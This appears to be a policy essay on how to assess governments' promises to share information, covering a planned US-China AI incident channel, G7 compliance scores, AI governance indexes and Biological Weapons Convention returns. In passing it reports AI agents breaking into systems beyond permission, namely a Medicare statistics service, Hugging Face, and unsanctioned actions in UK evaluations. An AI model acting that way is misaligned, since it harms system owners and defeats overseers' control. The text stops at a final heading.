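UDN reported that the two sides had settled on 27 November for the talks, but no other outlet has corroborated the date. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) stated that the governments had not announced a date. A week later, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the talks as planned for November. Whether they took place remains unconfirmed.

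The governments could also claim to have kept the promise without holding a separate session. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) took the "next exchange" to mean the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, where they discussed AI. Neither September text defines an exchange or specifies who must attend. An assessor should ask for a date, a list of participants and an agenda before counting a session, so that a few sentences between presidents are not counted as a working meeting of specialists.

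### Is anyone on the line?

There is no public sign that the channel is operating. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that Bessent was still saying on 10 November that the two countries were establishing it. Reports of what Xi, Trump and Bessent said about the Shenzhen meeting mention AI risks, guardrails and military decisions but not the channel.

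This silence is fairly good evidence that the line was not yet working. Governments have good reasons to announce a hotline, since it is partly meant to reassure people. Trump also came home from Asia with few concrete results, and a working line would have been an easy result to advertise.

The channel may well be on hold until the two governments settle its details. People involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side told Yuyuan Tantian, a Chinese state-media account, that time had been very short in September and that the two countries planned to take up specific problems in November. According to its article, published on Wallstreetcn as *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, the two sides still had to settle which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what to do about a party that fails to report. The last item is surprising because hardly any AI agreements so far have consequences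 for failure. Neither government has publicly confirmed the list.

### What neither text settles

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted at the outset that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what notices each side would give. Each of these open questions prevents a different measurement of whether the agreement is carried out.

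| Open question | What an assessor cannot do without an answer |
|---|---|
| Which incidents count? | Call a silence a breach, or calculate reporting completeness |
| Who staffs the line? | Check that somebody answers it |
| How fast is a notice due? | Distinguish a late notice from a prompt one |
| What must it contain? | Distinguish a useful warning from an empty message |
| What does the recipient do? | Tell whether a warning was handled properly |

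The lack of a threshold for sending notices is the most serious flaw. If either government sent no notices for a year, the other could complain but could not show a breach, because even concealing a grave incident would be consistent with the September texts.

Staffing is the easiest gap to close. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, called "who sits at each end" one of the real questions. The two governments could each name a contact point now, without agreeing on anything else, and then test the line. But a working line can still go unused. Beijing suspended a hotline with the United States in August 2022, and contacts through it stayed limited after the two countries agreed to restore it, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*.

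The word "promptly" sets no deadline, whereas the international health rules give a government 24 hours to report a serious outbreak after assessing it. A deadline also needs a starting point, and the incidents of summer 2026 show that the choice of starting point can decide whether a government is in breach.

A rule on what notices must contain would have to balance usefulness against secrecy. A notice that said only "we have had an incident" would give the other government little to act on, even if it arrived on time. But the most helpful details, such as how a system got past its controls, are ones a rival could exploit. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. Requiring a few facts, such as the date, the kind of system, the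 networks affected and whether the incident is over, would let an assessor score a notice while leaving out the details a rival could exploit.

Little has been said publicly about what the government receiving a notice must do. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article described by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued that the two countries lack a common understanding of how to respond to a notice, and that one of them could mistake a technical accident for an attack. The Straits Times quoted his example of AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. Neither government has a clear way to assure the other that it isn't attacking.

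LaRoche's example suggests that the channel needs to carry questions as well as warnings. The country whose systems have been entered will often notice first, and it will want to ask whether the intrusion was deliberate. Responses to questions are much easier to measure than warnings. A government knows how many questions it has sent, so it can calculate what share the other side answered, and how quickly, without knowing how many incidents its rival has hidden. Even if the two governments agreed only to answer within a day, each could reliably track whether the other complied, though a prompt answer might still be false.

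### Two incidents from the summer of 2026

Both governments made their promises after AI agents had caused security incidents. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of a statistics service run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes. In July, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models, according to VOA.

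These incidents are good cases for testing a reporting threshold. Three analysts gave VOA examples of what governments might report. They were not drafting a treaty, but their examples would give quite different results if each were used as the rule.

| Possible threshold | Medicare, June | Hugging Face, July |
|---|---|---|
| An autonomous agent enters systems in either country without permission (Triolo) | No, because Australia is neither country | Yes |
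| Serious physical or economic harm (Kyle Chan, Brookings Institution) | Probably not | Arguable |
| An accident or unexpected behaviour during AI research (Melanie Sisson, Brookings Institution) | Yes | Yes |

Washington would have had to send Beijing one notice under Triolo's example, none or one under Chan's, and two under Sisson's. If it had sent one, an assessor could have reported completeness of 100% or 50%, depending on the example used. Sisson also had a second category, deliberate attacks using AI. A government is unlikely to report an attack it ordered, so including this category would probably lower measured completeness.

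The public timeline of the Hugging Face case shows the problem with deadlines. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 and press coverage at the time. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, three days after it ended. On 20 July, seven days after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably been responsible.

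Suppose the American government had been required to give notice within 72 hours. If the 72 hours had run from the end of the attack, the notice would have been due on 16 July, four days before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved. If they had run from OpenAI's discovery, it would have been due on 23 July. Starting at the attack would punish a government for not reporting something nobody had told it, but starting at discovery would reward companies for noticing slowly. It would be better to start the legal deadline at discovery and publish the time from event to discovery separately, so that readers can see when detection was slow.

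For the Medicare case, an assessor would want the same two intervals, from the event to OpenAI's discovery and from the discovery to its notice to the Australian government. The published accounts don't give enough detail to calculate either. EconoTimes gives the month of the event but not the day, and no date for the discovery or for any notice to the government. Even if OpenAI published those two dates, knowing only that the event happened in June would leave the first interval uncertain by up to 29 days, far longer than any deadline governments are likely to consider.

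None of the AI agreements between governments required the United States to warn Australia. Both countries had signed the Seoul statement, but it only raises the possibility of sharing information about incidents. The US-China channel did not exist in June, and Australia would not have been a party to it. There is also no public sign that anyone sent a notice under one of these agreements. American and Australian security agencies work closely together, so a confidential warning is possible, but the AI agreements would have had little to do with it. Public information about the case comes from statements by the company and by the government whose system was entered.

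### Companies have to tell their governments first

Triolo told VOA that both governments would need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents before they could agree on a threshold for telling each other about them. I think he is right about the order, which affects how an assessor should interpret silence on the channel.

The United States has no general federal law that requires AI developers to report such incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, gives large developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours to alert an authority if people are in imminent danger. The act mostly concerns death, injury and catastrophic risk, so a break-in that hurt nobody could easily fall outside it. The state may, but doesn't have to, forward reports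 to the federal government, which made the promise to China.

China's national reporting duty covers cybersecurity incidents in general, not AI in particular. Since November 2025, most network operators have had four hours to report a relatively serious cybersecurity incident, and operators of critical infrastructure have had one hour. Both limits are much shorter than California's. However, the rules are written mainly for operators whose own networks are harmed. If a Chinese company's AI agent broke into a server in Ohio, the company might have no damage of its own to report, even though the US government would want to know about the incident.

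Delays and omissions at the two stages add up. If an American company takes the full 15 days to report to California, the state forwards the report the same day, and Washington takes its full 72 hours to notify Beijing, the warning arrives 18 days after the discovery even though everyone met their deadlines. If companies report half of the incidents they should and the government passes on 80% of what it receives, only 40% of the incidents reach the other side. The government could truthfully say that it shared 80% of the reports it received, but its rival would probably suspect it of concealment, even though companies had failed to report most of the missing incidents.

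## Scores built from public records: G7 pledges and national indexes

If the United States and China begin to send each other incident notices, they will probably keep most of them secret. Outsiders will have to judge the exchange from public records, such as laws, press releases and lists of signatories. Researchers at the University of Toronto have used such records to score the promises of G7 governments since 1996, and in 2026 two other groups used them to survey how about thirty countries govern AI. These methods are cheap and cover many governments at once, but the governments being judged decide much of what goes into the public record.

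### How the G7 Research Group scores a promise

Volunteers write the yearly compliance reports of the G7 Research Group, a network of scholars, students and professionals. They start from a list of every commitment the leaders made at a summit. At Hiroshima in May 2023 the leaders made 653 commitments, and the group chose 20 to assess. Hazra and Bisagni (2024), in *2023 G7 Hiroshima Summit Final Compliance Report*, say the choice reflects the breadth and focus of the summit's agenda. The 20 commitments are 3% of the total and are not a random sample, so nobody can extend the result to the other 633 with a known margin of error.

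For each chosen commitment, analysts define the terms and write down what would count as keeping it. They then search government documents and news reports for anything the members have done since the day after the summit. For 2023 they searched up to 15 May 2024, almost a full year. Each of the eight members (the seven countries and the European Union) gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for failing to comply or acting against the promise. The group averages these scores and converts the average into a percentage:

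percentage = 100 × (average score + 1) / 2

The 2023 promise to cooperate against synthetic drugs got the lowest score. Four members complied fully (+1) and four complied partly (0), which averages +0.50, and the group reported this as 75%. That figure does not mean that governments did three quarters of what they had promised. If every member had complied only partly with every promise, the summit would still have scored 50%.

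The average across all 20 commitments was +0.91, or 96%. Of the 160 scores given to members, 146 were +1, 14 were 0, and none were −1.

### Canada's full marks for AI at work

At their 2024 summit in Apulia, G7 leaders promised efforts to make AI promote inclusiveness and equal opportunities at work. *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (Rudolph and MacKellar, 2025) gives the scoring rule, under which a member needed at least four "strong actions" for +1. Strong actions include funding research on how AI will change work and setting up a retraining programme, while attending a meeting or expressing support is a weak action. A member with one to three strong actions, or at least four weak ones, got 0. The analysts would give −1 to a member that did less than that, cancelled earlier measures, or promoted AI at work without doing anything for inclusion.

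Canada received +1. Its entry lists more than 25 items dated between June 2024 and early March 2025, a few of which relate only loosely to the promise.

| What the analysts listed for Canada | How it bears on equal opportunity at work |
|---|---|
| A CAD 200 million regional programme to help smaller firms adopt AI | Pays for AI projects in firms; appears in four separate items |
| CAD 79.1 million for an Ericsson telecommunications project | To create 190 jobs and 1,200 student placements |
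| Launch of the Canadian AI Safety Institute | The analysts expected it to anticipate changes in work and protect workers |
| Signature of the Council of Europe's AI convention | The analysts credited the treaty with protections for workers |
| News that a minister would speak at a Canada–Italy forum on AI | None stated |
| Talks with the leaders of Indonesia, South Korea and Japan | Verbal support, which is weak under the rule |

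Canada probably took far more than the required four actions if one reads "inclusive" generously. But none of these items is labelled strong or weak, so a reader can't tell which four earned the score. The rule also doesn't specify whether a programme that ministers announced in the Prairies, Ontario, Ottawa and British Columbia counts as one action or four. A stricter analyst might have counted only measures aimed at people who could otherwise lose out, such as the plan to consult Indigenous groups about computing infrastructure. That analyst could easily have found fewer than four, and Canada's score would have dropped from 100% to 50%, because the scale has no step in between.

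The oddest item is the treaty, which Canada signed in February 2025 but had not ratified by October 2026. The analysts counted that signature as evidence that Canada was keeping a different agreement.

Seven members got +1 for this promise and France got 0, which gives an average of +0.88, or 94%.

### Which AI promises the group scored

None of the 20 commitments chosen for 2023 mentions AI. The closest, a promise to increase trust across "our digital ecosystem", scored 94%. The leaders issued the Hiroshima code of conduct for AI developers in October 2023, five months after the summit, so it was not among the 653 commitments the group chose from.

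For 2024, the promise about work is the only one of the 20 that the group classifies as AI. Two related ones concern digital divides and malicious behaviour in cyberspace. The summit made many more AI commitments than that. In *G7 performance on artificial intelligence, information technology and digitalisation*, Scott counts 33 technology commitments that year, over 85% of them (about 29) on AI.

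In 2025 the leaders made 70 technology commitments, about 47 of them on AI. The group assessed six of the 70, and Scott reports that compliance with those six averaged 83% by December 2025. She doesn't name them, so we can't tell whether any concerned safety information. None of the commitments scored for 2023 and 2024 did, so the high scores for those years don't show whether members keep commitments to share it.

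(Scott's historical figures also need some care. She gives 97% for 2023, while the group's own report has 94% for its one commitment under the digital economy. She puts the average over 22 technology commitments at 74% and the worst year at 72%, but the years that scored 94%, 97% and 100% would pull such an average above 75%.)

### Reading an average of 96%

In 2015 Angela Merkel, then the German chancellor, told journalists that independent institutions were monitoring "which objectives of our G7 meetings we actually achieve", and cited the University of Toronto's compliance rate of about 80%. Rudolph and MacKellar reprint her remarks at the front of their report. Merkel treated the compliance rate as a measure of results, but the 2023 scores show that it isn't one. All eight members got full marks for a commitment to reverse the first global fall in life expectancy in more than seven decades.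 No government could do that alone, and certainly not within a year, so the score can only reflect steps that each government took in that direction.

It also can't show that the promise caused those steps. The analysts count whatever a government did after the summit, including programmes it had planned long before. Leaders may also choose promises they expect to keep anyway, as Downs and his co-authors argued about treaties. Canada would very likely have subsidised AI in small firms even without the sentence about inclusiveness.

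With 146 of 160 scores at the maximum, the method also does little to distinguish between members. The best and worst members in 2023 were 0.10 apart, which is two partial scores over 20 commitments. If analysts had read a vague word more strictly in two cases, a top-ranked member could have dropped to the bottom.

Scores also depend on when they are measured. The group publishes interim scores before the final ones, and the final ones are usually higher. For the 2019 summit, the average rose from 62% to 75% and then to 79%. Such a rise is expected because the scoring rule counts actions, and a government's count falls only if it reverses one. The 83% for 2025 covers about half a year, so comparing it with the final 94% for 2024 would make governments seem to have become less reliable, when they may only have had less time.

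A high average still shows that governments did something visible about nearly all the chosen topics, and that the analysts found no open refusal. The reports cite a public document for each action, and the group invites corrections and may change a score, so a critic can dispute a particular +1. The low scores are probably more informative than the high ones, because almost every government gets full marks. For example, a parliamentary committee could start by asking about the four partial scores on synthetic drugs.

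### Company reports under the Hiroshima Process

In 2024, G7 governments asked the OECD, a research and policy organisation of mostly wealthy countries, to develop a way of monitoring whether AI companies were following the Hiroshima code. The result is a questionnaire whose questions, according to the OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, follow the code's 11 actions. Organisations answer online and describe how they assess and manage risks, report incidents and share information.

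The OECD tested a draft of the reporting framework between 9 July and 6 September 2024 with 20 organisations from ten countries. The UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process reporting framework* (2024) lists AI developers, start-ups, universities and firms that specialise in AI compliance and auditing among the participants. Five of the ten countries, including Israel and Switzerland, were outside the G7. No organisation from France or Italy took part, although Italy held the G7 presidency.

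Companies report voluntarily, and neither the OECD nor the UK government describes any step for checking their answers, so the framework appears to be self-assessment. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI also sat on the task force that advised on its design. They know better than most which questions a developer can sensibly answer, but they had an interest in questions they could answer well.

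Counting the companies that have filed a report is the most obvious way to measure the framework's success, but this count has a severe denominator problem. An assessor would need a list of all the organisations that develop advanced AI, and even then, none of them is required to file a report. Twenty reports could come from nearly every important developer or from a small minority. The October 2024 plans also included a brand to identify participating organisations, which would reward a company for filing regardless of what its answers reveal.

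Questions about practices can also mislead, because a company that has a procedure for reporting incidents but has never used it can give a truthful and impressive answer. It would help to ask each company how many incidents it reported in the past year, and to which governments. Those governments could compare the answer with their own logs, which would come close to verifying that part of the self-assessment. The comparison would also show which governments had information they could have passed on to others.

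### Twenty-four countries and 130 indicators

In November 2026 the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in Beijing, published a much broader assessment, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*. It examines how well 24 countries have prepared to govern the most capable AI systems. Thirteen of the countries have high incomes, eight have upper-middle incomes and three have lower incomes. The assessors looked for public evidence up to 31 August 2026.

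The framework has six dimensions: institutions, technical safety, verification, monitoring and response, accountability, and international coordination. These are divided into 22 indicators, which are divided into 130 yes-or-no questions. For each indicator, the assessors place a country in one of five tiers, from S at the top through A, B and C to D. Each tier has its own conditions, and a country gets the highest tier whose conditions it meets; the assessors don't add up the answers. They treat S and A as "relatively stable arrangements" and report how many countries reach them, but give no overall scores or ranking.

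| Indicator | Countries in tier S or A, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | 16 |
| Taking part in international mechanisms | 14 |
| Cross-border notification, case sharing and joint exercises | 7 |
| Incident reporting and sharing of near misses | 6 |

Twice as many countries do well on joining international bodies as on exchanging risk information through them. The assessors conclude that routine information sharing and joint exercises are still at an early stage. They are probably right, but their indicator doesn't measure routine information sharing. Readers can easily check this in the appendix, which lists every question, condition and type of source.

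| Question in the appendix | Main source | What a "yes" shows |
|---|---|---|
| Does the national computer emergency team belong to an international network? | Membership lists | Membership |
| Has the country signed an arrangement with another to share information on AI risks? | Cooperation memoranda | A text |
| Has it issued a joint AI warning or guidance with a foreign institution since 2024? | Signatory pages | Joint work on a public document |
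| Has it joined a multinational exercise with an AI scenario since 2024? | Exercise reports | Practice |

These are the only questions under cross-border notification, and none covers whether the country has ever told another about an incident. Membership alone puts a country in tier C, and any one of the other three puts it in B. Tier A requires the exercise and either the memorandum or the joint document, and S, the top tier, requires all three. A government could therefore reach S without having notified anyone. It could not rise above B without joining an exercise, even if it had sent notices.

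The indicator on international participation is even closer to an attendance record. Its questions cover membership of specialist bodies, participation in multilateral forums, a seat on a standards committee, signatures on joint statements, joint evaluations and the hosting of a conference. In joint evaluations countries do exchange work, as the institutes' network has shown. But a country can reach tier A without any if it belongs to the standards committee, attends multilateral meetings and has hosted a summit.

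The assessors acknowledge that adopting a rule is not the same as implementing it, and many of their other questions require a record of action. To reach tier A for incident reporting, a country needs an official reporting channel, a legal duty to report, and published official records of specific AI incidents that it has received, handled or reported since 2024. The last condition requires evidence of use, the third of the five levels, and may explain why only six countries qualify. However, it sets no minimum share of incidents, so a government could meet it by publishing its handling of one incident while ignoring fifty others.

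Some counting rules also affect what the tiers mean for an agreement between governments. General cybersecurity rules don't count unless they explicitly mention AI, so China's duty to report network incidents within hours would earn nothing by itself. State laws can count, so California's law on AI incidents could count for the United States, even though the state doesn't have to forward the reports to the federal government. The September 2026 undertaking between Washington and Beijing came after the cut-off date, but if next year's assessors treat it as a signed arrangement, both countries will get credit whether or not anyone answers the line.

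The assessment's recommendations include cross-border specialist contact points, escalation criteria and response deadlines. These would be good measures of whether an information-sharing agreement can work, but none of the 130 questions covers whether a country has agreed on them with another country.

It matters who wrote the assessment because the 24 governments it covers, including China's, have a stake in the result. Zeng Yi, of Renmin University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, led the programme with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. The writing group came from those two Beijing institutions, the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences and the World Internet Conference itself. The contributors included Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and some European organisations such as SaferAI, but no leading American developer. None of this shows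 that the writers favoured anyone. They published their criteria, so a sceptic could repeat the work for any country and compare the tiers.

Some governments publish far more than others, which also biases the scores. The World Internet Conference says that a "no" means only that its assessors found no evidence in the sources they searched. The countries it counts as "no" therefore include both those that have no arrangement and those whose arrangements the assessors could not find.

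### A dataset that records absences

A team from Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce and the think tank The Future Society dealt with this problem more carefully in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, August 2026). They studied 19 countries and territories plus the European Union. They left out the United States and China, which they identify as home to the companies that build the most capable models. Thirteen of their jurisdictions also appear in the World Internet Conference's sample.

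They used only the texts of laws, official guidance, strategies and bills, not summaries or news reports. From each text they extracted the provisions on general-purpose AI in four areas: assessing systemic risks, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. For each provision they recorded who has to do what, and with what legal force. Only 22% of the provisions were in binding law.

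When the team found no provision in an area, it recorded a *confirmed absence* only after a researcher had searched every class of source for that jurisdiction and an outside expert had received the findings without pointing to a further text. If the researcher could not finish the search, or the team was not satisfied with it, the team recorded "coverage uncertain" and investigated further. The team acknowledges that a confirmed absence is only the result of a defined search, so a provision could still exist.

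A hypothetical example shows why it is useful to separate "no" from "uncertain". Suppose a survey of 20 countries finds a duty to report incidents in six, confirms that nine have no such duty, and leaves five uncertain. The true share of countries with the duty is between 30% and 55%. If the survey records the five uncertain countries as "no", it will report 30% as if that were exact, and the share may rise the following year because researchers searched harder, even if no law has changed.

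Schwab and colleagues found provisions on serious incidents in ten of the 20 jurisdictions, including the European Union. France and Germany have none of their own but are subject to the Union's. The other eight, including Canada, Switzerland and Taiwan, had no qualifying provision. These governments may still hear of incidents through personal contacts or general cybersecurity rules, but they have little assurance of having anything to pass on to a partner. The provisions in the ten jurisdictions also differ in legal force, since Japan and Kenya have no binding law in any of the four areas. Many of the reporting duties in the dataset use channels that governments had created for other purposes.

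Half the sample in the dataset has incident provisions, whereas the World Internet Conference found relatively stable arrangements in a quarter of its own sample. These results are compatible, but the percentages aren't directly comparable, because the first measures whether a rule exists and the second measures whether there is a rule, a channel and at least some recorded use. A country with a reporting duty but no published case would count in the first and would usually land in tier B in the second.

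Schwab and colleagues say they did not observe whether anyone files the reports or whether authorities act on them. They also excluded defence and national security, because governments often leave the rules in those fields unpublished and an outsider can't tell a secret rule from no rule. The exclusion is sound, but some of the most important safety information, such as a model's ability to help with cyberattacks, may be shared under those rules.

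The dataset also counts only duties that arise after serious harm. In July 2026 the UK's institute disclosed 19 events, across ten evaluation runs, in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. The dataset would not count a law that required reports of such events only when they hurt nobody. The World Internet Conference does ask about near misses, so its coverage is better on this point.

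### Two invented governments

An example with two invented governments, North and South, shows how far all these scores can depart from the conduct that matters. Each government has promised a neighbour to share information about serious AI incidents, and each learns of ten such incidents in a year.

North passes a law that makes developers of general-purpose AI report serious incidents, opens an office to receive the reports, signs a memorandum with its neighbour and joins a multinational exercise. It publishes how it handled a few incidents at home but tells the neighbour about none of the ten incidents. South passes no law, signs no memorandum and announces nothing, but its security agency quietly tells the neighbour about all ten within a day.

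| Measure | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| G7 method, with four strong actions needed for +1 | +1 (100%) | −1 (0%) |
| World Internet Conference, cross-border notification | Tier A | Tier C or D |
| Middle-power dataset, serious incident reporting | Binding provision | Confirmed absence |
| Reporting completeness towards the neighbour | 0% | 100% |

The public measures rank the two governments in the wrong order. Real cases will rarely be this extreme, because a government that intends to share information usually needs an office and rules for doing so, and a government that has them is more likely to share. High scores are therefore weak evidence of sharing, and a low score in a country that publishes most of what it does is a reason to check whether the office or rules are missing. But only the neighbour could fill in the last row for South, and even the neighbour could not fill it in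 for North unless it learned about the ten incidents from someone other than North.

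## Counting annual declarations: the Biological Weapons Convention

The scores from Toronto and Beijing depend on what governments choose to publish. The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention have instead agreed to send one another a report every year, and have exchanged these reports since 1987. An assessor therefore knows who should have filed and can calculate the percentage that did.

### What governments declare

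The Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It has 189 parties but, unlike the treaty on chemical weapons, no international organisation to implement it. According to *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025), a background paper by the BWC Implementation Support Unit, the Unit gives administrative support, and the parties decided in 2022 to enlarge it from three people to four. The Unit collects the parties' reports and passes them on, but nobody has the job of checking whether they are true.

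The parties agreed on the exchange in 1986 to "prevent or reduce the occurrence of ambiguities, doubts and suspicions". They call the reports *confidence-building measures*, and a government's yearly set of forms is its *return*. The forms covered four subjects at first and eight from 1991, until the parties dropped one in 2011.

| Form | What it asks about | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| A, part 1 | Research centres and high-security laboratories | 1986 |
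| A, part 2 | Biological defence programmes | 1991 |
| B | Unusual outbreaks of disease | 1986 |
| C | Publication of research results | 1986 |
| D | Contacts between scientists | 1986, dropped in 2011 |
| E | Laws and regulations | 1991 |
| F | Past offensive and defensive programmes | 1991 |
| G | Vaccine factories | 1991 |

Returns are due by 15 April and describe the previous calendar year. Governments have no legal duty to file them. *BWC confidence building measures*, a 2024 article by Shearer and colleagues, notes that the parties originally described the returns as "politically binding" and still disagree about whether that obliges governments to file or only encourages them to. An assessor who calls a missing return a breach is therefore taking one side in that disagreement.

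### A rising count

No more than half of the parties filed in any year before 2021, according to Shearer and colleagues. The count has since risen. *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025), a CBW Events briefing by Richard Guthrie, who reports on the Convention's meetings, lists 106 returns in 2023 and 113 in 2024. These represent about 57% and 60% of the parties at the time. By 12 September 2025 the Unit had received 108 returns that year, or 57%, and it expected the year to set a record.

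Much of the increase probably came from training. According to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025), the Unit's chief told the parties in Geneva in August 2025 that the Unit had run 55 training activities since 2022 for 1,888 people from 145 parties. He said the number of parties that had never filed had fallen from 62 in 2020 to 35. He warned that donations had paid for most of this work and that the progress could be reversed without them.

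This is good evidence for the managerial school's view that governments often fail to do what they promised because they lack staff or knowledge. It is much weaker evidence about the countries that worry other governments most. Russia says it has filed every year since 1987, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says China has done so since 1989. If both statements are true, neither country contributed to the recent rise.

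The Unit's paper also shows that having a national contact point can be a poor guide to whether a party files returns. Of the 19 parties in the Middle East, 18 had given the Unit details of a contact point, but only 12 had filed a return in 2025 by September. Sudan had named a contact point but had never filed. The United Arab Emirates had filed in at least three of the previous five years but was not on the list of parties with a contact point.

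### What the count leaves out

The share of parties that "take part" depends heavily on what an assessor counts as taking part. The Unit's figures for 2025 support all of these answers:

| What the assessor counts | Parties | Share of 189 |
|---|---|---|
| Has ever filed | 154 | 81% |
| Filed in 2025, by 12 September | 108 | 57% |
| Filed by the April deadline | 67 | 35% |
| Filed every year from 2020 to 2025 | 63 | 33% |
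| Filed a return the public can read, by mid-August | About 36 | 19% |

Late returns count the same as punctual ones in the annual total. The Unit had received about 88 returns by mid-August 2024, so about 25 of that year's 113, or 22%, arrived at least four months after the deadline. Lateness may not matter much for a list of vaccine factories, which changes slowly. It would matter more for an unusual outbreak, though an annual form is a poor way to warn of one anyway.

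The count includes returns that are nearly empty. The cover page lets a government tick "nothing to declare" or "nothing new to declare" for each form. Both answers can be accurate, since a small country may have no biological defence programme and a laboratory may do the same work for years. But the pages would look the same whether an official had checked every laboratory or simply repeated last year's answers. Japan has promoted a step-by-step approach, in which a government new to the system starts with only the forms for which it has information. This is a sensible way to help beginners, but some of the growth in the count may therefore consist of partial returns.

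The officials who fill in the forms may not have the information they need. At a workshop in late 2024, the Unit polled about 60 national officials who deal with the Convention. Of those polled, 42% had worked on returns for only one or two years, and about half said they needed guidance or significant help. Many countries also told the Unit that their contact point has no legal power to demand information from other ministries or institutions, so a government could file an honest return that leaves out many of its laboratories.

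Outsiders can do little to find such gaps. The UN's website for the returns, UNODA's *BWC Confidence Building Measures* (2026), lists the parties that have filed but publishes a return only if the government that filed it consents. In 2025, about 65% of filers restricted their returns to other parties to the convention.

Other governments can read all the returns, but only 7% of the polled officials, or about four people, said they regularly did so, while 59% said they hardly or never did. The sample was a small group of workshop attendees and presumably did not include intelligence analysts, who may be the keenest readers. The parties' annual meeting, which receives the Unit's report on its work, has not made up for the lack of readers. CBW Events reported that the 2023 and 2024 meetings held no substantive discussions and described the December 2025 meeting as entirely procedural.

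Few studies also analyse what the returns contain. Shearer and colleagues interviewed 53 people and identified concerns about completeness and accuracy, along with low participation and restricted access. Interviews can show whether people trust the returns, but not how many answers are wrong. To estimate that, researchers would have to sample countries, compile their own lists of laboratories from scientific papers, tenders and safety licences, and check how many appear on form A. Even then they would mostly catch careless omissions, because a government hiding a laboratory would try to keep it out of those sources too.

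Counting annual declarations leaves part of the denominator problem unsolved. The number of returns to expect is known, but nobody knows how many laboratories, outbreaks or programmes they should list. A 60% submission rate therefore measures the share of expected returns that were filed, not how complete their contents are.

### The Soviet returns

The Soviet Union took part in the exchange from the start. If Russia's account of its filing record is right, it submitted all five annual declarations from 1987 to 1991, while most parties sent none. During those years it was running the largest biological weapons programme in history. Much of the work was done at Biopreparat, a network of institutes that presented itself as a civilian producer of drugs and vaccines.

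The forms of that period made the concealment easier. They covered laboratories, outbreaks, publications and scientific contacts, and the section on laboratories concerned work for permitted purposes. No form had a question about current or past weapons programmes. A government could give a laboratory's correct name and address, describe its defensive research and leave out the rest. The Soviet returns omitted the offensive programme, which the government denied having.

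Other governments learned about the programme in other ways. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described it. American and British experts visited several Biopreparat sites in January 1991 and left more suspicious. Boris Yeltsin's government acknowledged the offensive work only in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, partly by completing the Convention's new form F on past programmes.

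Despite the admission, the United States has complained for years that Russia's returns do not show whether it destroyed the old programme's weapons-related items or converted them to peaceful use. Governments describe their past programmes in Form F, but the form gives nobody the right to visit the sites and check the description.

Filing a declaration is evidence of compliance only if compliant governments are more likely to file than governments that cheat. If 90% of compliant countries with large biological industries file every year, and so do 90% of cheating ones, then learning that such a country has filed should not change an assessor's suspicion of it. A cheating government may even file more reliably, because a missing declaration attracts attention and a false one has almost no downside. The Soviet Union's declarations were a nominal commitment of this kind, and a table of submission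 rates would have ranked it above many governments that had no biological weapons but did not file.

The Unit's chief told the parties in 2025 that returns are "neither declarations nor a substitute for verification" and were not designed to assess compliance. Russia and Iran agreed on that point. Governments still cite their filing records as evidence that they take the Convention seriously, as Russia did at the same meeting and China does on its foreign ministry's website.

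### The case for unverified declarations

A government benefits from writing its own return because officials must find out which laboratories and programmes exist in their country to fill in the forms. Guthrie argues that this makes ministries and agencies talk to one another when they otherwise would not, and that it can reveal where a country needs help. The government gets these benefits even if no other government reads the return, but only if its officials do the work afresh each year, which the submission count can't show.

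Returns also create a baseline. The Unit's archive holds more than 2,300 of them, and a reader who compares one country's returns over a decade can notice a new laboratory or a defence programme that has disappeared. Other governments can then ask that country's national contact point about the change. In the Unit's poll, 77% of respondents saw value in discussing returns collectively, which suggests that the officials think the archive could be more useful.

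A written statement that nobody can test today can also be tested later. If a defector or a satellite photograph reveals an undeclared laboratory, the government can't easily say that nobody asked. This argument has some force, but it is much stronger when the questions are precise. The Soviet returns would have been far more damaging to Moscow if the original forms had asked directly about offensive programmes, as form F has since 1991.

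Governments therefore argue about the questions as well as the answers. Russia wants a new form on military biological work that countries carry out abroad, which fits its long-running accusations about American-backed laboratories in former Soviet states. Whatever the merits of those accusations, a government can complete every form without mentioning such work. The parties last made substantial changes to the forms in 1991, so the questions predate most modern biotechnology.

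### Peer visits, verification and the talks in 2026

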